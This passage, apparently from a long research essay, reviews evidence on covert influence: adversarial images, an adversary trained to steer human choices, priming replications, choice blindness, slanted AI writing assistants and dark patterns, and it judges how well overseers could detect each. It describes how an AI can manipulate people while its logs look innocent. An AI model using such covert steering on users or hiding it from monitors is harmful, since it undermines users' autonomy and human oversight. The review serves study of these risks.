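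An inspector would be unlikely to notice a 52% effect by looking. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. Even after 2,500 independent choices, the margin of error would be about 2 points, so telling 52% from chance takes thousands of choices. A monitor with the original file could easily detect changes to the pixels, and could run a classifier to see which label they favoured. But the classifier would be only a weak guide to people's choices, since for individual images the correlation between people's bias and that of a network not used in the attack was between 0.13 and 0.29.

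It is only partly clear why the changes work on people. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people responded more to changes from networks that compare distant parts of an image than to changes from networks that build up from small patches. The first kind tended to follow the edges of objects. The researchers conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. These patterns are a modest example of the kind of unknown regularity that the air conditioner argument depends on, although they affect people only weakly.

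### Guessing what an altered image is for

An inspector might at least be able to guess which error an adversarial image was meant to cause. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how machines had labelled images made to fool them. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. They chose between the network's label and a random one, and picked the network's 74% of the time. In another experiment, most people did better than chance at matching labels to patterns that look like television static.

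Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and found much less agreement between people and the network than the headline figures suggest. Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of participants choosing from 48 labels agreed with the network at above-chance rates, but a participant needed to match it on only 2 of 48 images to be counted. Average agreement was about 10%, where guessing would give 2%, and none of the 335 people in the two experiments of this kind agreed with the network on even half the images. For handwritten digits with a few altered pixels, which are closest to a hidden change in an ordinary picture, agreement was 16%, where guessing would give 11%.

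The choice of labels also affected how often people agreed with the network. For example, one pattern contains a bright orange curve, and the network classifies it as a volcano. People can guess "volcano" if the alternatives have nothing to do with orange curves, but less easily if they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives, but fell to 28.5% when all four labels suited the image, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

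I think the two papers are compatible, because people can often see a resemblance once someone suggests it but can seldom tell from the image alone which resemblance affects the machine. An overseer has a harder task, because nobody supplies a short list of possible effects with one correct answer.

### Stronger effects from more robust networks

Engineers can make a network harder to fool by training it on adversarial images with the correct labels. To fool such a "robust" network, an attacker has to change the picture in ways that have more influence on its classification, and these changes also have more influence on what people see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed 119 people altered photographs, each for a fifth of a second, and asked which of nine kinds of animal they had seen.

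They measured the total change as the straight-line distance between two images, treating each image as a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. On this measure, two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of up to 30 doesn't stop people recognising the animal. Spread evenly, a change of 30 is about 20 levels per number on the 255-point scale.

At that distance, changes computed from an ordinary network had very little effect on people. Changes of the same size from a robust network led people to name a different animal about 90% of the time. When the researchers targeted a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, up to the same distance, had no effect. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

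These effects are far larger than those in the earlier experiments, but they are also less hidden. People say "dog" because the altered picture now looks like a dog, and an inspector would probably say so too. One could even argue that it has become a picture of a dog and that nobody has been fooled. But the experiment does show that an alteration can't be judged by its size. A monitor that compared the two files and passed any change below 30 would treat harmless noise the same as a change that makes people see a different animal.

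An inspector's own impression is also less useful when people differ, as they did over the dress. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, produced such disagreements deliberately. They generated handwritten digits on the border between two readings, such as 3 and 7, and collected 116,715 judgements from 246 people. They then tuned a separate network to each person's answers, which improved the predictions for 241 of the 246. They used pairs of these networks to generate digits that the two people should read as different numbers. The pairs disagreed as intended significantly more often than a random baseline. The method shows that someone with enough data on two people can aim a different effect at each of them with a single image, although disagreement is easy to cause with ambiguous digits.

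An overseer who uses a robust network as a stand-in for human viewers may misjudge what people see. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with four robust networks and 1,008 images, each generated so that two of the networks confidently disagreed about it. One might classify an image as a lion, for example, and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), whereas the majority view of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

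The average agreement had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two networks agrees with whichever label a person picks. The informative result is that none of the four networks matched people's choices noticeably better than the rest. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images were chosen to be difficult for networks, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pictures. Still, an overseer who wants to know how people will see an unusual image would do better to ask a few people.

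### An adversary that learns to steer choices

In all these experiments the effect comes from a single image. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, instead trained a program to influence people over a series of moves, none of which is unusual by itself. They first recorded people playing a simple game and trained a small neural network to predict each player's next choice. They then trained a second program, the adversary, against this simulated player until it was good at producing the behaviour they wanted, and only then tested it on real people.

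In the first game, the player repeatedly chooses between two squares and sees either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The adversary tries to get the player to choose a target square as often as possible. Before each choice, it decides whether to put a reward behind one square, both or neither, but it must place exactly 25 rewards behind each square over the whole game. The 157 players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

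In simulations, the adversary begins by rewarding the target square until the player settles on it. It then places rewards behind the other square when the player is unlikely to choose it, so they count towards the 25 but the player never sees them. If the player strays, the adversary briefly rewards the target more often. Some players tend to return to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, so the adversary hides a reward behind the other square on the turn after such a try.

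A log of what the player saw would contain only smiling and sad faces, and an auditor who checked the totals would find 25 rewards on each side. To detect the steering, the auditor would need to compare the timing of the unseen rewards with the player's choices. The player behaves fairly sensibly given what they saw, much like the judge who hears only the results of the investigation the prosecutor chose.

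The second game tests attention. Players press the space bar when they see a common shape and hold back when they see a rare one. They made 11.7 mistakes on average over 350 trials when the adversary chose the order of the shapes, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This is a small increase, but the adversary could change only the order and received no information about the player's responses.

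In the third game, the player receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and can invest any share with a partner. The investment triples, and the partner decides how much to pay back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible in the partner's role and another to leave both sides with equal earnings. The first earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random, and the second left a smaller gap in earnings than the random partner did. The selfish adversary started with high repayments to gain trust, then cut them, and repaid nothing in the last round. The fair one also made generous early repayments when the player invested very little. An overseer who saw only the opening rounds of such a game could easily mistake one adversary for the other.

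In these games, an AI could learn to influence people by practising on simulated ones, even though the simulation was crude and its data came from people who had never faced an adversary. The adversary was less effective against real players. In the first game, it got them to choose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the simulated player. The simulation also had to resemble people. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the simulated player to choose the target only 58.1% of the time.

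### From pictures and games to beliefs

None of these experiments changed anyone's beliefs about anything important. The people who judged one vase more cat-like than another had to pick one, and they didn't come to believe it was a cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed single altered pictures and asked what they were, people made relatively few mistakes even at the largest cap of 16 levels. The subtle alterations decided people's answers only when the obvious content of the pictures didn't settle the question.

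This limits the worry that a small bias could matter a lot across millions of people. The researchers are right that an effect too weak to notice in one person can be reliable in a population, and a shift of 2 percentage points among a million people would change 20,000 choices. But that figure assumes the million people are otherwise evenly split between two nearly identical options, and most shoppers and voters have stronger reasons to prefer one. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the politician look more or less trustworthy. Five years later, Veerabadran and colleagues still listed whether this could be done as an open question.

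The method for altering images also doesn't transfer directly to text. A pixel can become slightly brighter without anyone noticing, but there is no equally small change to a word, and a reader can see every word of a chatbot's reply. The games are a closer comparison, because a chatbot also chooses what to show and when, and can adjust to each response. Sohl-Dickstein fears video, audio and text generated for one person from their online history. But the players in Dezfouli and colleagues' games learned about the squares only from the adversary and had a few cents at stake, whereas a customer of the supplement shop can look the product up elsewhere, ask a friend or close the window.

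## Psychology experiments on priming and on what people can report

Chatbots influence people mainly through words, and from the mid-1990s many psychologists believed that a few ordinary words could change how people behave without their noticing. They called this priming, meaning that an earlier stimulus influences a later response without the person intending it or being aware of it. If the strongest claims were true, a chatbot could steer readers with words that had no obvious bearing on the subject, and an overseer reading the transcript would be unlikely to spot them. Independent researchers have tested these claims, and most have failed. Overseers could also misjudge how a chatbot's words affect people, because the psychologists knew every word their participants had read, had a plausible theory of what the words would do, and still seem to have been wrong.

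### Words about old age

Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996) reported the most famous example in *Automaticity of Social Behavior*. They told 30 New York University students that the experiment was a language test. Each student had to make a four-word sentence from each of 30 sets of five jumbled words. One version of the test contained words that Americans associate with old people, such as "Florida", "bingo", "wrinkle" and "knits", but none related to slowness. The other version had neutral words in their place, such as "thirsty" and "clean". As each student left, an accomplice with a hidden stopwatch timed their walk along 9.75 metres of corridor.

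The students who had read the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 30 new students, the averages were 8.20 and 7.23. They concluded that the words had activated a stereotype of old people that included slowness, and that the students had acted it out. To check that the words hadn't just made people sad, they gave the same test to 33 other students, and those who read the old-age words were slightly more cheerful, if anything.

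Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment with 120 students in Brussels, using infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. They first asked 80 people which words they associated with old age, so that the French version would suit Belgians. The old-age words made no significant difference. Students who had read them took 6.27 seconds, compared with 6.39 for the others.

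Doyen and colleagues then tested whether the experimenters' expectations could produce the effect. They recruited ten students as experimenters and spent an hour persuading half of them that the old-age words would slow people down, and the other half that the words would speed people up. Each experimenter tested five people, following a strict script. The researchers said that the sensors were unreliable, so the experimenters timed the walks by stopwatch as well. The average times, in seconds, were:

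| Experimenter expected old-age words to cause | Words the person read | Sensors | Stopwatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Old age | 6.95 | 7.25 |
| Slower walking | Neutral | 6.52 | 6.73 |
| Faster walking | Old age | 6.07 | 5.80 |
| Faster walking | Neutral | 6.01 | 6.43 |

According to the sensors, the old-age words slowed people down only when the experimenter expected them to. People also walked more slowly when their experimenter expected slowness, whichever words they had read. Using stopwatches, experimenters who expected faster walking mistakenly recorded a difference of 0.63 seconds, while the sensors measured almost none.

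All the experimenters used the same script, so a transcript of what they said wouldn't explain why some people slowed down and others didn't. Doyen and colleagues suggest that the experimenters conveyed their expectations through their behaviour, but didn't test this. The study had only fifty participants and ten experimenters, so its result needs replicating as much as the original did.

It is unclear whether the experimenter's expectations affected the 1996 study. Doyen and colleagues write that it reported no precautions to keep the experimenter who gave the test from knowing which version each student had. But Bargh and colleagues say that the experimenter packed the tests in advance and picked packets at random. Even so, Doyen and colleagues found that a glance at the sheet revealed the version.

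### How a doubtful effect came to look solid

Earlier experiments had also failed to find much of an effect, but researchers hadn't presented them as failures. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a history of the finding on a blog about replication in psychology, describes an experiment that Dijksterhuis and colleagues published in 1998. Old-age words slowed people by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with 1.04 and 0.79 standard deviations in the original experiments, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 1998 paper focused instead on people who had read the words and then judged Princess Juliana, the Dutch Queen Mother, and who walked faster. Other papers also reported that priming worked only under some condition, such as in people who were very self-conscious, without emphasizing that there was no overall effect.

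Small experiments make this problem worse, because they can produce significant results only by finding large effects. With 15 people in each group, a difference must reach about 0.75 standard deviations to pass the usual test of significance. Suppose that 200 laboratories run experiments of this size on a cue that does nothing. On average, five will find a significant difference in the predicted direction by chance, and all five will report a large effect. If publication bias leaves the other 195 results unpublished, readers will see only the five apparent successes.

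Statisticians can correct for publication bias when they combine studies in a meta-analysis. Some methods estimate how much less likely a non-significant result is to be published. Others check whether small studies report bigger effects than large ones, and extrapolate to the effect expected from a perfectly precise study. Replication Index applied a method of the first kind to 15 tests of old-age priming published by 2012, and estimated an average effect of 0.42 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.71. If the true effect were 0.42, an experiment with 30 people would have had about a 20% chance of a significant result, and the chance of two such experiments both being significant would have been about 4%.

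Corrections for publication bias don't always settle whether a priming effect is real. Van Elk, Matzke and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analyses are no substitute for registered replications*, applied two of them to the same studies of whether reminders of religion make people more helpful. Under one correction, publication bias accounted for the entire effect, while under the other, some effect remained. Dai and colleagues (2023) concluded from a large meta-analysis that priming in general was real and that the effect remained after the best corrections. But in the preregistered studies they included, where researchers had committed to a plan before collecting data, the average effect was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing.

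New experiments are better evidence than corrections of old ones. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 attempts to repeat priming experiments as exactly as possible. They included only claims that a cue changes people's thinking, attitudes or behaviour, and not just how readily a related word comes to mind. The results depended heavily on who had done the work:

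| Replication team | Attempts | Significant effect in the original direction | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included an author of the original study | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Independent | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

The interval around the independent teams' average runs from −0.03 to 0.03, so the typical effect is unlikely to be large enough to matter in practice. Some defenders of priming argue that it depends on details researchers don't yet understand, which an outside team may get wrong without realising. That could explain the pattern, but so could bias in the original teams' work. If the defenders are right, priming would also be a poor tool for manipulation, because a company can't rely on a technique that fails when new people try it.

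Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023), in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, offer a better defence. They reviewed 36 projects in which several laboratories repeated one experiment, and counted only four successes. They suspect that many of the participants were bored. The projects often had to discard 20% to 40% of their data, for instance because participants failed attention checks. In some projects the manipulation itself failed. If a procedure meant to make people sad leaves them no sadder than the control group, for example, researchers can learn little from it about the effects of sadness. Baumeister and colleagues also argue that journals may find a failed replication more newsworthy than a successful one. These are reasonable objections to particular projects, but they aren't evidence that priming works. Even Baumeister and colleagues say that more than a dozen multi-laboratory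 tests of priming had "essentially zero success".

Daniel Kahneman, who had featured priming prominently in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, urged the leading researchers to settle the question by running rigorous replications themselves. According to Replication Index, a study with 400 participants would have had about a 98% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, but the researchers never ran one.

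### The kinds of priming that held up

Some priming is real. Mac Giolla and colleagues explain that people recognise the word "doctor" faster after reading "nurse" than after reading "cat" because activating one idea makes related ideas easier to bring to mind. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* suggests that this may be sensible, since related things tend to appear close together.

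Something similar can happen when people barely see the first word. In masked priming, a word flashes up too briefly to read comfortably, and a pattern then covers it. In a 1992 review quoted by Replication Index, the psychologist Anthony Greenwald considered it well established that people can extract some of the meaning of a single word shown this way. The evidence for more ambitious claims about subliminal effects is weaker. Many of these effects have been hard to replicate, and it isn't certain that participants were ever completely unaware of the hidden words.

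These effects concern quick responses to a related word, usually within moments. The claims that failed generally required a much longer chain, in which a word brought to mind a stereotype or goal, which then led to a complicated action that the person might have had other reasons to take or avoid. Yet the reported effects were large. *Priming of Social Distance?* lists four experiments in which reminders of money made people less helpful, less generous or more distant, by 0.64 to 0.86 standard deviations. Rohrer and colleagues tried to replicate such findings in 2019, and Mac Giolla and colleagues cite that attempt as one of the field's failures.

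Later research has also failed to confirm the effects of other well-known cues. Many studies had reported that a picture of watching eyes makes people behave better, for example by giving more to charity, but *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* cites a comprehensive meta-analysis that found no overall effect. In a 1979 experiment, people who had read phrases about hostility judged a man to be more hostile. Many laboratories repeated the experiment, and the *Registered Replication Report on Srull* (2018) concluded that the method doesn't produce an effect researchers can routinely detect.

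A visible cue in a text and a plausible explanation of how it works are therefore weak evidence that the cue affects people. The idea that "bingo" makes people walk slowly once seemed convincing, so the supplement shop's overseer could also be wrong to feel sure that the remark about a big week at work made the sale. The remark is more likely than "bingo" to influence someone because it gives the user a reason to choose the faster product, but that explanation is still only plausible.

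### Whether people know what influenced them

An overseer could also ask users what influenced them. In *Telling more than we can know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often can't answer this, because they have little direct access to the processes behind their own choices. In Doyen and colleagues' summary, a person may be unaware of the stimulus, of their own response, or of the connection between the two. The sleepless user of the supplement shop presumably knows what the chatbot wrote and which product they bought, but may be unaware of any connection between them.

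What people report also depends on how researchers ask. In Doyen and colleagues' first experiment, only four of the people who had read the old-age words said the sentences had to do with old people. But when the whole group guessed which of four pictures matched the hidden theme, they picked the old person more often than chance would predict. So some had noticed more than they said, or at least more than they could put into words.

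In the simpler check that Bargh and colleagues used, none of the walkers believed that the words had affected them, and only one of a separate group of 19 students saw any connection between the words and old age. The researchers took this as evidence that the influence was unconscious. But if the words had no effect, the walkers were right that they hadn't been influenced. Similarly, when a user denies that an AI influenced them, the denial doesn't show whether they were unaffected or were affected without noticing.

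### Swapped choices

The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from experiments on choice blindness, in which people seem not to notice that someone has secretly swapped their choice. In the first, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but sometimes used sleight of hand to hand over the other one. People pointed out the swap in only 13% of these trials. In most of the rest, they gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) summarises later studies, which found that people could come to like the rejected option more.

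How often people notice a change varies a lot with the material. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that people caught 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% between sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, where the researchers altered people's ratings on a scale, people noticed the change in 40.5% of 264 trials. Children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of swaps, which suggests people are harder to fool about things they know.

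People can also notice a swap without mentioning it. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that adolescents pointed out about 10% of swaps at the time, but detection rose to more than half when the researchers asked afterwards. To investigate why, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a computer 30 times, and swapped the choice in eight trials. People objected to 56% of the swaps as they happened. Afterwards, the researchers told them there had been swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs. They identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned before, and rarely picked an unswapped pair.

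Their pupils also widened, a common sign of surprise, when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they said anything. Many who had kept quiet at least once thought that they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made a mistake. Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people often notice without saying so. The evidence is strong for their colour photographs but weaker for faces. In a second experiment with 23 people and black-and-white portraits, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, and they made more false guesses. Eight swaps in 30 trials also give people more chance to become suspicious than the two or three in some earlier studies. Some choice blindness may therefore be genuine, especially when the options look alike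 and the person doesn't care much.

In a related reply to Nisbett and Wilson, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues argue that people can describe their choices better if a careful interviewer helps them recall how they made them. A company could interview a few users this way, but hardly millions. It also can't rely on the reasons that users volunteer. Eight of the ten people who never objected in Grassi and colleagues' first experiment said they had given reasons for choosing the pictures they were shown, even though they knew they had chosen different ones. In a transcript, such explanations would look the same whether the speaker hadn't noticed the swap or was just being cooperative.

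### Writing assistants that take a side

Experiments with AI writing assistants have tested whether the assistants influence people's opinions and asked people whether they noticed. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others used an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its words by pressing a key. The assistant ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, with hidden instructions to argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

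People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that it is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Letting the assistant write for them doesn't fully explain this, because people wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and only 11.5% came entirely from the assistant. The effect was strongest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, which suggests that convenience played some part, but it was still there among those who took four to six minutes.

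The assistant also seems to have changed what people thought. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. These effects are modest, about a fifth of the size Bargh and colleagues reported for walking speed in their first experiment, but they come from groups of about 500 people rather than 15.

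Few people noticed the slant in the assistant's suggestions. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. But outside raters who read a sample of the suggestions judged that 86% of the complete sentences supported the intended side. An overseer reading the suggestions would probably have spotted the slant more easily than the people using them.

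Only about a third of those who agreed with the assistant, and a fifth of those who disagreed, said it had inspired or changed their argument. The researchers also asked everyone at the end what they had thought before the task. Since people were assigned to groups at random, the groups' average answers should have been similar, but the assistant had shifted these recollections by 14% of a standard deviation. Asking users afterwards how much a chatbot changed their views could therefore understate the change, because they may misremember what they thought before.

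A follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, dealt with this by asking participants for their opinions weeks in advance. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes its two experiments, which involved 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some wrote alone, some had an assistant that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing. The assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing alone, and it moved them more than the list did.

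The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted none of its suggested words. These people chose to reject the suggestions, so the comparison between them and the control group is not fully random. But in the earlier study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing probably started further than average from the assistant's position, which makes their shift towards it more impressive.

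In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a slanted assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its side, while the control group didn't. Again, most people missed the slant. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that three-quarters of those who saw the suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

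These results are more believable than the old priming claims because the samples are large and it isn't surprising that an argument about the death penalty affects people's opinions on it. But four of the researchers worked on both studies, and in priming research the effects disappeared when independent teams looked for them, so a replication by another group would be valuable. The surveys also measured opinions only shortly after the writing, so they don't show whether the change lasted.

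The mechanism is unsettled. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information explains the whole effect, because the slant appeared from the first sentence people wrote, whereas gradual persuasion should have built up over the post. They also argue that the influence was partly subconscious, because people were so unaware of it. Neither argument is very strong. People could have accepted a suggestion for the first sentence without changing their opinion, and a person can consciously weigh an argument without noticing that all the arguments come from one side.

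The comparison with the list is better evidence that the form of delivery matters, though people may have paid less attention to a list. Williams-Ceci suggests several other explanations. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find that one side's arguments come to mind more easily. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations, and a log of suggestions and keystrokes would be consistent with all of them.

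Williams-Ceci and colleagues also tested whether telling people about the bias would protect them. They warned some participants before the writing task and told others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped", said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, users who knew a chatbot might be sycophantic were misled less often. The simulated users could calculate how far to discount each statement. A real person who has read a general warning still has to work out which of their thoughts came from the assistant, and most participants in the writing experiment didn't believe it had influenced them at all. Naaman himself writes down his thoughts before asking an AI for help, so that he at least has a record of where he started.

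## Experiments and surveys on dark patterns

Long before chatbots, websites gave companies a cheap way to influence customers and measure the results. A dark pattern is an interface design that leads users to make choices they otherwise wouldn't, often against their interests. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010.

Most people who shop online will recognise these three dark patterns. A subscription takes one click to start, but the link to cancel it is in small grey type at the bottom of a settings page, behind several screens of offers to stay. A checkout page has travel insurance already ticked, so the buyer pays for it unless they untick the box. A clock beside a discount counts down from ten minutes and restarts when the shopper reloads the page.

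In each case, a recording of the visit would show an inspector the whole design. But the recording would look the same whether the buyer wanted the insurance or overlooked the ticked box.

### Counting dark patterns

Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, looked for dark patterns on about 11,000 popular shopping websites. Their program opened product pages, added products to the basket and went to the checkout as a shopper would, saving the text it came across. Software then grouped similar pieces of text, and the researchers read through the groups. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of those checked, and more popular sites were more likely to have them. The true number is probably higher, because the method covered only a sample of each site's products and only text, so it would have missed a cancel link that was hard to see because of its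 colour.

Reading the text isn't always enough to classify a design. Countdowns to real and false deadlines can look identical in a screenshot, and an inspector has to reload the page or come back later to tell them apart. Mathur and colleagues found 234 deceptive designs on 183 of the sites. They also found 22 companies that supplied shops with ready-made dark patterns. Two of these companies openly advertised features that enabled deceptive messages.

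Mathur and colleagues define dark patterns partly by their effect, as designs that lead people into decisions they might not make if they were fully informed and able to choose alternatives. Their crawl involved no customers, so they couldn't measure this effect. They instead counted designs of a kind that experts expect to have it. That expectation is reasonable for a pre-ticked box, but experts can be wrong about what a cue does, as the priming experiments showed.

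### Mild and aggressive designs

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured the effect of dark patterns by randomly assigning Americans to different versions of an offer. The offer was a paid plan to protect them from data theft and identity theft, and participants learned only at the end that it was fictitious. The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, the choices were "Accept (recommended)" and "Other options", and people had to click the second to find a way to refuse. In the aggressive version, people who tried to refuse had to read more about identity theft and wait ten seconds before they could move on.

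Strahilevitz (2022) gave the results in slides for California's privacy regulator:

| Version | Accepted, among people who finished | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusing |
|---|---|---|
| No dark patterns | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

The mild version more than doubled sign-ups, and the aggressive version nearly quadrupled them. Less-educated people were more likely to give in. The gap between the two columns implies that roughly one person in eight abandoned the aggressive version, compared with a few per cent for the mild one.

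Participants also rated their mood at the end, and the aggressive version annoyed them much more than the mild one. This helps explain why mild designs can escape complaint. To complain, a customer has to be annoyed, connect the annoyance with the design, and think complaining is worth the trouble. An extra click behind a button marked "Other options" is unlikely to meet any of these conditions, although the experiment suggests that over half the people who accepted the offer in the mild version would have refused a neutral one. A company that tries many designs and drops those that draw complaints could easily end up with the mild ones, even if nobody there meant to hide anything.

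A field experiment by Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) also found that hiding an option affects what people choose. They asked people to install a browser extension that, while they browsed, randomly varied the design of cookie banners, the pop-ups that request permission to collect data. Hiding the choices behind an extra click had the largest effect of the dark patterns they tried, and changing only the banner's appearance had smaller effects. Even without any dark patterns, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. An inspector who saw a manipulative banner followed by a click on "accept" would therefore often be wrong to conclude that the banner caused the click.

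### Whether people notice

Di Geronimo, Braz and colleagues (2020), in *UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them*, examined 240 popular phone apps. They recorded themselves using each app for ten minutes and searched the recordings for dark patterns. They found at least one in 95% of the apps, and an average of 7.4 per app. These figures are much higher than those for shopping sites, partly because the researchers counted any design that seemed to benefit the app over the user, including pop-ups that ask for a rating. Even the researchers sometimes overlooked dark patterns when watching the recordings, so they reviewed the recordings in pairs.

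They then showed 589 people 30-second videos of apps and asked after each one whether it contained any malicious designs, defined as designs that trick or manipulate the user. For videos that did contain a dark pattern, 55% of answers were "no", 20% were "not sure" and only 25% were "yes". People did worst with a clothes shop that had added insurance to the basket by default, where just 14% said "yes". Even these figures overstate how often people spotted the dark pattern, because when the researchers later revealed it to those who had answered "yes" or "not sure", only 24% said it was the one they had in mind. Before anyone had mentioned malicious designs, 366 people had explained their rating of an app, and 7% of them brought up anything of the kind.

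Someone about to pay in an app may check the basket more carefully than someone watching a video. Participants also became more suspicious after the first video, once they knew what the researchers would ask.

In Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021), in *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, people knew from the start that they were looking for designs that might influence them. The researchers showed 406 British adults ten pages based on real services, nine of which contained dark patterns, for 10 to 40 seconds each. With this help, 59% of people correctly identified at least five of the nine. The researchers then explained each dark pattern and asked how likely it was to influence the participant, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The results for five of the pages were:

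| Page | Identified the dark pattern | Average rating of influence on oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel offer with warnings of high demand and few rooms left | 84% | 0.39 |
| Clothes advert where refusing means agreeing that one likes "lame clothes" | 71% | −0.85 |
| Video service that starts the next episode by itself | 49% | 0.72 |
| Flight booking with a confusing, pre-selected choice about marketing | 40% | −0.14 |
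| Page for closing an account, with the relevant option obscured | 16% | 0.36 |

People were much better at spotting urgent messages than pre-selected choices or a hidden way out. This makes sense, because an urgent message has to attract attention to work, whereas a pre-ticked box works best on someone who doesn't look at it.

### Whether noticing protects people

Noticing a design didn't always make people feel safe from it. Participants spotted the hotel's warnings more often than anything else, but on average they still thought such warnings would influence them a little. Overall, people who identified more dark patterns considered themselves slightly less easy to influence, but those who were generally more aware that websites influence them did not. These ratings are all self-reports, so they have the weaknesses already described for people's accounts of their own choices. Participants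 also worried more about other people than about themselves, which suggests that some were overconfident.

The best behavioural evidence is indirect. Luguri and Strahilevitz's aggressive version was hard to miss, since it made people wait and visibly annoyed them, but it still produced more sign-ups than the mild one. Some dark patterns work by making the better choice tiresome, so a customer who has clicked through four screens of offers may understand exactly what the company is doing and give up anyway. Awareness should help more against a false countdown, which depends on a false belief, or a pre-ticked box, which depends on inattention.

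Most people in Di Geronimo and colleagues' study failed to notice a dark pattern when asked about it directly. This matters for policy because one argument against regulating dark patterns is that people can look after themselves. *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, by Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, describes sceptics who believe that motivated consumers can and will resist manipulative interfaces. Motivation may well help, but people can't try to resist a dark pattern they haven't noticed.

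### Scoring chatbots for dark patterns

A chatbot has no boxes to tick, but its replies can serve similar purposes. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tested language models for six kinds of behaviour that they classed as dark patterns:

- brand bias, or favouring the developer's own products;
- user retention, or encouraging the user to see the chatbot as a friend;
- sycophancy, which here means being at least slightly dishonest to reinforce what the user believes;
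- anthropomorphisation, or presenting itself as a person;
- harmful generation, such as writing misinformation on request;
- sneaking, or changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it.

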